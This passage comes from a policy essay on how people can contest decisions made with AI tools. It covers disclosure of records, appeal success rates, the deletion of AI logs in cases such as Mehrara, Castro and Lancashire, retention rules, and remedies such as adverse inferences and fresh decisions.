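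An organisation may also refuse to release a record because it contains legal advice, sensitive security information or a supplier's trade secrets. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice dealt with trade secrets by having a regulator or court inspect them. Judges can use the same method for other claims of secrecy.

McMahon privately inspected disputed documents in the grants case, where the government was still withholding 96. The government argued that many were confidential legal communications. No lawyer took part in 36 of them, but the government said these were also confidential because officials from several agencies had been pursuing a shared legal aim. McMahon replied that this reasoning would make almost all coordination between agencies secret. One of the 36 was an email acknowledging that some grants had received no individual analysis, which is the sort of record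 a grantee needs to contest a decision.

The lawyers on other emails worked for DOGE and had no authority to represent NEH. One of them had asked whether a draft press release had gone to NEH's own general counsel. McMahon ordered the release of all 96 documents, which shows that copying a lawyer into an email is not enough to protect it from disclosure. In *Mobley*, by contrast, Workday's own lawyers had directed the bias tests that stayed secret.

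Security usually justifies blacking out only part of a log. The Washington cities withheld sensitive computer code and details of an active police investigation but released the rest of the conversations. A benefits department could likewise black out another person's details or a fraud trigger in a prompt and release the rest.

Private inspection by a judge works less well for finding omissions. A judge who reads only the AI summary can tell whether it contains legal advice, but may not notice that the sentence about seizures is missing. A protective order at least lets the claimant's lawyer, if she has one, compare the summary with her medical file.

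Documents can also become public once a court relies on them. In February 2026 McMahon refused to keep two staff lists and an exchange of text messages confidential, because the public is presumed to have access to documents used to decide a case. The exhibits in the grants case are public, so any grantee can look for the rationale ChatGPT gave for their own project.

### How many people challenge decisions, and how many win

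Most people never use any of these routes. KFF, an American health policy organisation, studied Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that many older Americans use in place of the standard public programme. In 2023 the insurers fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests to approve care in advance. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the refusals they appealed. KFF's figures, which were similar for 2024, cover decisions made with and without AI.

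As with the appeals against UnitedHealth, the 81.7% covers only the refusals that people appealed, so it isn't the error rate for all refusals. Successful appeals amount to 9.6% of all refusals (0.117 × 0.817). If people had also appealed the remaining 88.3% of refusals, the total share reversed could have been anywhere from 9.6%, if none of those appeals succeeded, to 97.9%, if all of them did. The true figure is probably well below 81.7%, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, but we can't tell from the appeals how far below. A reversal also doesn't prove that the first decision was careless, since the doctor may have sent new evidence.

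British claimants have won roughly two thirds of Personal Independence Payment hearings in recent years, and the same caution applies to that figure. It is still encouraging for someone deciding whether to appeal, because it covers people who went through with an appeal.

Bid protesters get relief far more often than GAO upholds their protests. GAO closed 1,737 cases in the year to September 2025 and upheld 53 protests, 14% of those it decided on the merits, according to Crowell & Moring's *2025 GAO Bid Protest Annual Report* (2025). Yet protesters got some form of relief in 52% of cases. Bradley's *Inside GAO's 2025 Bid Protest Report* (2025) explains that this figure includes cases in which the agency voluntarily took corrective action. Corrective action accounts for about 850 cases. It doesn't guarantee that the protester wins the contract. Salient's first protest led the agency to evaluate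 the bids again, and it chose the same rival.

Evidence on whether representation helps is mixed. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2017 that people with a representative won disability benefits at 2.9 times the rate of those without one. But representatives often earn a fee only if the claimant wins, so they have a reason to choose stronger cases. James Greiner and Cassandra Pattanayak (2012) avoided this problem by having a Harvard legal clinic offer help to a random selection of people with unemployment benefit appeals. Of those offered help, 76% won, compared with 72% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some of the others found a representative elsewhere, which would have narrowed the gap.

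The Harvard result came from hearings where the claimant could usually tell her own story and the judge knew what to ask. Nobody appears to have measured whether help matters more when the error is in an AI output, but it may, because the claimant has to know that a record of the output might exist, ask for it by name and compare it with a long file.

A union or advice agency can see enough cases to examine the system behind the decisions, which even a good lawyer with one client can't do. The Houston teachers' union and Legal Aid of Arkansas both did this. An adviser who handles 30 refusals from the same department could notice that most of the letters deny a need recorded in the claimant's medical file. She could then request the tool's standing instructions once and use them in all 30 appeals.

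## Records that were never made or were deleted

Suppose the disability claimant asks for the AI summary of her medical file and the department replies that it has no copy. Neither side can then prove whether the summary left anything out. Putting the burden of proof on the claimant lets the department benefit from the missing record, but putting it on the department may force it to reopen a refusal that was correct. Which side should bear the burden depends partly on why the record is missing.

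### Never kept, expired or destroyed

The caseworker may have pasted the file into a personal chatbot account. The conversation is then on the supplier's servers, where the caseworker can delete it and the department can't search for it. Sanford reports in *As Washington state government officials embrace AI, policies are still catching up* (2025) that Washington State's labelling guidance asks staff to disclose the exact wording of the prompt, the model and the name of the human reviewer. Following that guidance would at least preserve the prompt.

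US federal guidance gives agencies an excuse for such gaps. Under the National Archives and Records Administration's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, an agency hasn't necessarily "received" material that is only on ChatGPT or Claude. Someone first has to capture it in an agency system and use it officially. But the memo, which Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026) dates to 21 August, also treats reliance in decision-making as a sign that something is a federal record. An official who reads an AI summary on a personal account and refuses a claim because of it has relied on it, so the agency ought to have captured it. King County, in Washington State, has a simpler rule, under which prompts and results are public records if they relate to county business.

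A log may also be missing because a routine rule deletes all logs after a fixed period. This is the most innocent explanation, because the rule applies whether a summary was good or bad.

The worst case is the destruction of records after a dispute was foreseeable, whether or not it was deliberate. A department that leaves its routine deletion running after a claimant complains destroys evidence it should have kept. American employers, for example, must preserve the relevant records from the time someone files a federal discrimination charge until the case is over.

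### Mehrara and the daily deletion

Canada's immigration department deletes the material its Chinook software generates every day. Fatemah Mehrara challenged this practice after an officer refused her a study permit.

Mehrara, an Iranian with a background in chemical engineering, had run a production business until the pandemic halted it. She wanted to do a master's in management at Royal Roads University, and explained in her study plan how it would help her run a new workshop. The officer doubted that she would go home afterwards. According to the officer's notes, this was mainly because her son would be travelling with her, which weakened her ties to Iran, and because the course didn't seem a logical step in her career.

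Mehrara's lawyers wanted the officer's working notes, any risk indicators and the spreadsheet in which Chinook had displayed the application. None of these still existed, so instead of asking the court to order their release, the lawyers argued that the record was incomplete and that the court should stop presuming that officers who use Chinook have considered all the evidence.

In *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024), Justice Michael Battista of the Federal Court of Canada rejected both arguments. Mehrara still won, because the officer hadn't explained why a woman whose husband was staying in Iran had too little reason to return, or why the detailed study plan was unconvincing. Battista could see this from the application and the officer's reasons alone. He sent the case to a different officer.

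He dealt separately with each kind of deleted material:

- The working notes were temporary reminders, which the department's manual compares to a "post-it note", and the officer's final notes had replaced them.
- The spreadsheet held nothing else that the department's main case system didn't also hold.
- Risk indicators warn officers about patterns that the department has detected in past applications, such as signs of fraud. The main system recorded none for Mehrara, and the officer testified that she didn't know what they were.

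Battista also cautioned that daily deletion "may not reflect best practice" and that the missing material might matter in other cases, particularly those with risk indicators. But Battista made no order about the practice, and the department faced no consequences for the deletion. According to Administrative Law Matters, the ruling entitles people to know "not much at all" about the use of such tools.

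The ruling should carry less weight when the tool is generative. Battista relied on evidence that Chinook, at least in its current version, doesn't rework or characterise the evidence. A summarising tool does, and once the department deletes a summary, no other system holds the same text.

The deletion also meant that one uncertainty counted against Mehrara. Her expert, the immigration lawyer William Tao, produced a 1,105-page affidavit but said he didn't know whether Chinook still showed officers historical trends. The officer's spreadsheet would have settled the question. Without it, Battista concluded that no concern arose on that point.

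Part of the judgment could help the disability claimant. Battista distinguished earlier cases in which an applicant had submitted evidence that was missing from the official record, and the department couldn't confirm that the decision-maker had received it. Canadian courts treated that as unfair. If the caseworker saw only the summary, the specialist's sentence never reached her either. The department would reply that the caseworker had access to the whole file, and the claimant would then need to show that the caseworker didn't open it.

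### Contracts undone by thin records

Procurement reviewers have been harder on organisations with poor records. None of the next three decisions mentions AI.

In GAO's *Castro & Company, LLC* (2025), the US Federal Election Commission had bought accounting support from a company called CME for $1,831,111. Castro had bid $1,793,354, the lowest of seven prices, but the evaluators rated its technical approach "marginal". Three things were missing from the agency's file:

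- CME already supplied a contract specialist who worked with the official choosing the winner. That official said she had considered the conflict of interest, but the agency had no record of her analysis.
- The evaluators criticised Castro for lacking "timeline details", which the agency's requirements didn't ask for, and never identified any other detail that was missing.
- Nobody had recorded why the official left Castro's bid out when she weighed quality against price.

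GAO accepted that an agency doesn't have to keep every document, but held that the agency bears the risk if the remaining documents can't support its decision. GAO wrote that without an adequate record or a reasonable explanation, it has "no option but to make an adverse inference". It told the agency to examine the conflict, evaluate Castro again and make a new decision. SmallGovCon's *GAO Checks the Math* points out that GAO never decided whether Castro should have won.

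The decision is useful to bidders who suspect that AI wrote a stock criticism of their bid. Castro only had to ask what the sentence about timelines referred to, and the agency couldn't answer. Castro didn't have to show who or what had written the sentence.

The second case depended on recordings that the agency had kept. The Defense Intelligence Agency had chosen General Dynamics for intelligence work worth about $815 million, after hearing bidders present their proposals. The evaluators' only criticism of one rival, SOSi, was that it had cited an obsolete computer network when answering a question about video systems. GAO listened to that answer for its decision, *Amentum Technology Inc.; SOS International LLC* (2026), and found no mention of the network. (SOSi had mentioned it once, in answer to a different question, but the agency didn't rely on that.) The evaluators had also praised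 General Dynamics for mentioning "upskilling" its staff and marked down Amentum, the existing contractor, for failing to mention it, although Amentum used the word on the recording.

The files contained no support for either finding, so GAO recommended a new evaluation. The false weakness in Trax's bid had been harmless because the selecting official didn't rely on it, but here the official had cited the network when explaining why SOSi came second. GAO couldn't tell who would have won otherwise, so it gave the protesters the benefit of the doubt. If the agency had wiped the recordings, GAO would have had only SOSi's denial to weigh against the evaluators' account.

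The English case most closely resembles a corrupted log. Lancashire County Council chose Virgin Care over two NHS trusts that already provided the service for a children's nursing contract worth up to £104 million. Virgin scored 78.5% and the trusts 74.43%. Almost all of the gap came from one mark on each of two questions.

Five evaluators had agreed the scores at a meeting while a procurement manager typed notes. He deleted some points when the evaluators abandoned them and kept others that they disagreed about. After the panel had settled the scores, it discussed what feedback to give the losing bidders. He typed notes on that discussion in the same file and overwrote some of the original comments, and he couldn't later remember which ones. The evaluators didn't see the notes until the trusts sued. The council also backdated three evaluators' individual notes before handing them over.

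In *Lancashire Care NHS Foundation Trust & Anor v Lancashire County Council* (2018), Mr Justice Stuart-Smith of the High Court accepted that the council didn't need a complete record of the evaluators' meeting. But it had to be able to explain its scores, and it was relying on notes of the meeting to do so. Four of the five evaluators testified, but the judge found that they were largely reconstructing the discussion from those notes. He couldn't tell whether any error had changed the result without marking both bids again, which isn't a court's job, so he had to set aside the council's decision. The law firm Capsticks concluded in *Conducting moderation meetings* (2018) that a court can set aside a public buyer's award even if nobody shows that the errors cost the challenger the contract.

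These outcomes can be reconciled because, in each case, the missing record hurt the party that needed it to make an argument. Mehrara needed Chinook's material to show that the software had affected the officer. The election commission and the council needed their records to defend their scores. The disability claimant should therefore base her case on the contradiction between the refusal and her medical file, rather than on what the AI summary omitted, and leave the department to defend its decision. But benefits departments don't always have the strict documentation duties that public buyers do.

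### How long organisations keep records

| Rule | How long | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | At least six months | Only logs that the organisation using the system controls; not yet in force |
| California employment rules | At least four years | Keeping the data doesn't entitle an applicant to see it |
| US federal guidance on AI materials | Depends on the type of record | The agency classifies its own records |
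| Canadian practice with Chinook | Less than a day or so | Everything goes before anyone can ask |

The AI Act requires organisations to keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise (European Commission, *Article 26*). The amended *Article 113* postpones this duty to December 2027, along with the other high-risk rules.

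California's rule is much better for applicants. The California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) confirms that, since October 2025, employers must keep this data for at least four years. The rule applies even to tools that only assist a human, according to Data Protection Report's *California's anti-employment discrimination regulations now include AI, expand retention requirements* (2025). Applicants generally have three years to complain to the state, so the data should still exist if they complain on the last day. Proskauer's *California's New AI Employment Regulations Are Set to Go Into Effect* (2025) says the rule covers data about individual applicants and data reflecting decisions or outcomes. An AI summary of someone's CV seems to fit that description, but it is less clear that a recruiter's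 prompt does.

The American archives' memo gives summaries the weakest protection. It lets agencies destroy an "intermediary" record as soon as they have used it to create a later one. An agency might argue that a summary is intermediary and delete it once the refusal letter is written. The claimant could reply, with good reason, that the underlying schedule excludes records that provide evidence of decision-making, and that the memo requires agencies' policies to protect the legal rights of people affected by their work. But she would probably be making this argument after the agency had deleted the summary. The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* advises agencies to decide which prompts and outputs to keep according to risk, which helps claimants only if agencies consider the risk to claimants.

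A six-month log can expire even if the applicant asks for it in time. Here is an invented example from an EU country after the AI Act's rule takes effect:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 January 2028 | An employer's tool ranks the applications and creates a log |
| 3 April | The employer fills the job and rejects the other applicants |
| 2 June | A rejected applicant requests her personal data |
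| 30 June | The employer calls the request complex and takes two more months |
| 10 July | The log reaches six months, and the system deletes it |
| 2 September | The employer's reply is due, without the log |

The applicant made her request 38 days before the log expired. European data protection authorities advise organisations to answer sooner if the data would otherwise be deleted, but automatic deletion will continue unless someone stops it. The Act doesn't specify when the six months for keeping logs begin. If the employer had counted from the rejection instead of the ranking, it would have kept the log until 3 October, a month after the reply was due.

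The applicant could have asked the employer to preserve the log. Article 18 of the GDPR lets people require an organisation to keep data it no longer needs if they need it for a legal claim. The request can be one sentence long, and anyone considering a challenge should send it before working out what else to ask for.

It would not have helped Mehrara, because Chinook's material is deleted within about one day, and people refused a Canadian visa abroad normally have 60 days to go to court.

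### Remedies for a missing record

Courts have drawn adverse inferences for centuries. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith didn't produce them, so the judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality. The rule stops a party from benefiting by hiding or destroying evidence, which gives organisations a reason to keep their records.

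It may be wrong to infer that a missing record was faulty, because that depends on why it was deleted. Suppose 30 of every 100 disputed refusals rested on a faulty summary. If the department deletes every summary after six months, the chance that a missing one was faulty is still 30%. But if staff delete summaries only after people complain, and remove 15 of the 30 faulty ones and seven of the 70 sound ones, the chance rises to 15 in 22, or 68%. American federal courts make a similar distinction for electronic evidence. They can presume that lost material was unfavourable only if a party meant to deprive the other side of it, though they can order milder measures for carelessness.

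An adverse inference should also be limited to what the missing record would have shown. A court could presume that the summary omitted the specialist's sentence, but it shouldn't presume that the claimant qualifies for the benefit, because her medical file can prove or disprove that.

**Shifting the burden of proof** requires no finding of bad faith. The department would have to show, from whatever evidence it still has, that the caseworker considered the need for supervision. The Amsterdam court took a similar approach with Uber, as does Colorado's presumption. This suits the case of the personal chatbot account, because only the department could have stopped its staff from using a tool that left it without records. But an honest organisation may lose because memories fade, as the Lancashire evaluators' had within months. The burden should therefore shift only if the organisation had a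 duty to keep the record or had been asked to keep it.

**A fresh decision** was the result, or the likely next step, in all four cases above. It works best when the original evidence survives. A new caseworker could read the claimant's medical file, so nobody would have to guess what the old summary contained. A fresh decision seems the fairest remedy when a log expired under a published rule before anyone complained.

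If the remedy for missing records is a fresh decision, the organisation loses little except time, so it has no strong reason to keep better records. It may also repeat the mistake unless someone reads the file without the AI tool. A fresh decision is also little use to a job applicant once the employer has hired someone else. She would need compensation, and to get it she would have to show what she had lost.

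### Cost, privacy and candour

Storage is cheap. A 500-word summary takes up about three kilobytes, so a million of them would fit into three gigabytes, less than many phones have free. The text of a million 40-page files would need about 100 gigabytes. Finding, checking and redacting records when people ask for them costs more, but organisations can reduce that cost by filing each log with the case it belongs to. Neither GAO nor the English court expected buyers to keep everything.

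Data minimisation is a more serious objection to keeping logs. The GDPR requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. A log of medical summaries is attractive to thieves, and some claimants would rather the department deleted theirs. But letting someone contest a decision is a legitimate reason to keep the record of how it was made, and the GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for data needed for legal claims. The principle supports keeping the log for a limited period more than deleting it immediately. A department could keep the log until the last deadline for a challenge has passed, or longer if someone complains, and then delete it. Claims about patterns of discrimination require keeping data for longer, though usually without names.

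Battista raised the problem of candour and thought judicial review would become "unworkable" if courts received notes of everything officials had thought along the way. This concern is fair for an officer's reminders to herself, but not for an AI summary. Keeping a prompt also doesn't mean that everyone gets to read it.

Officials who know that their employer logs every prompt may switch to personal accounts, which would leave no record. In 2025 the city of Everett was planning to restrict staff to Microsoft Copilot unless they obtained an exemption. Bellingham let its staff use other chatbots, and its IT director told Sanford that "keeping that sort of grip on things is not productive". He was talking about a fast-moving industry, and he may be right about drafting routine emails. But an organisation can't guarantee a record of decisions about people's benefits or jobs if it can't control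 which tools its staff use.

Keeping working papers can also protect the people who wrote them. One of the Lancashire evaluators, Dr Karen Slade, had condensed the contract's specification into an aide-memoire before marking the bids. The trusts argued that it had introduced criteria the council never published. The judge rejected the argument after hearing her explain how she had used the aide-memoire and finding that her score sheet wasn't confined to its points.
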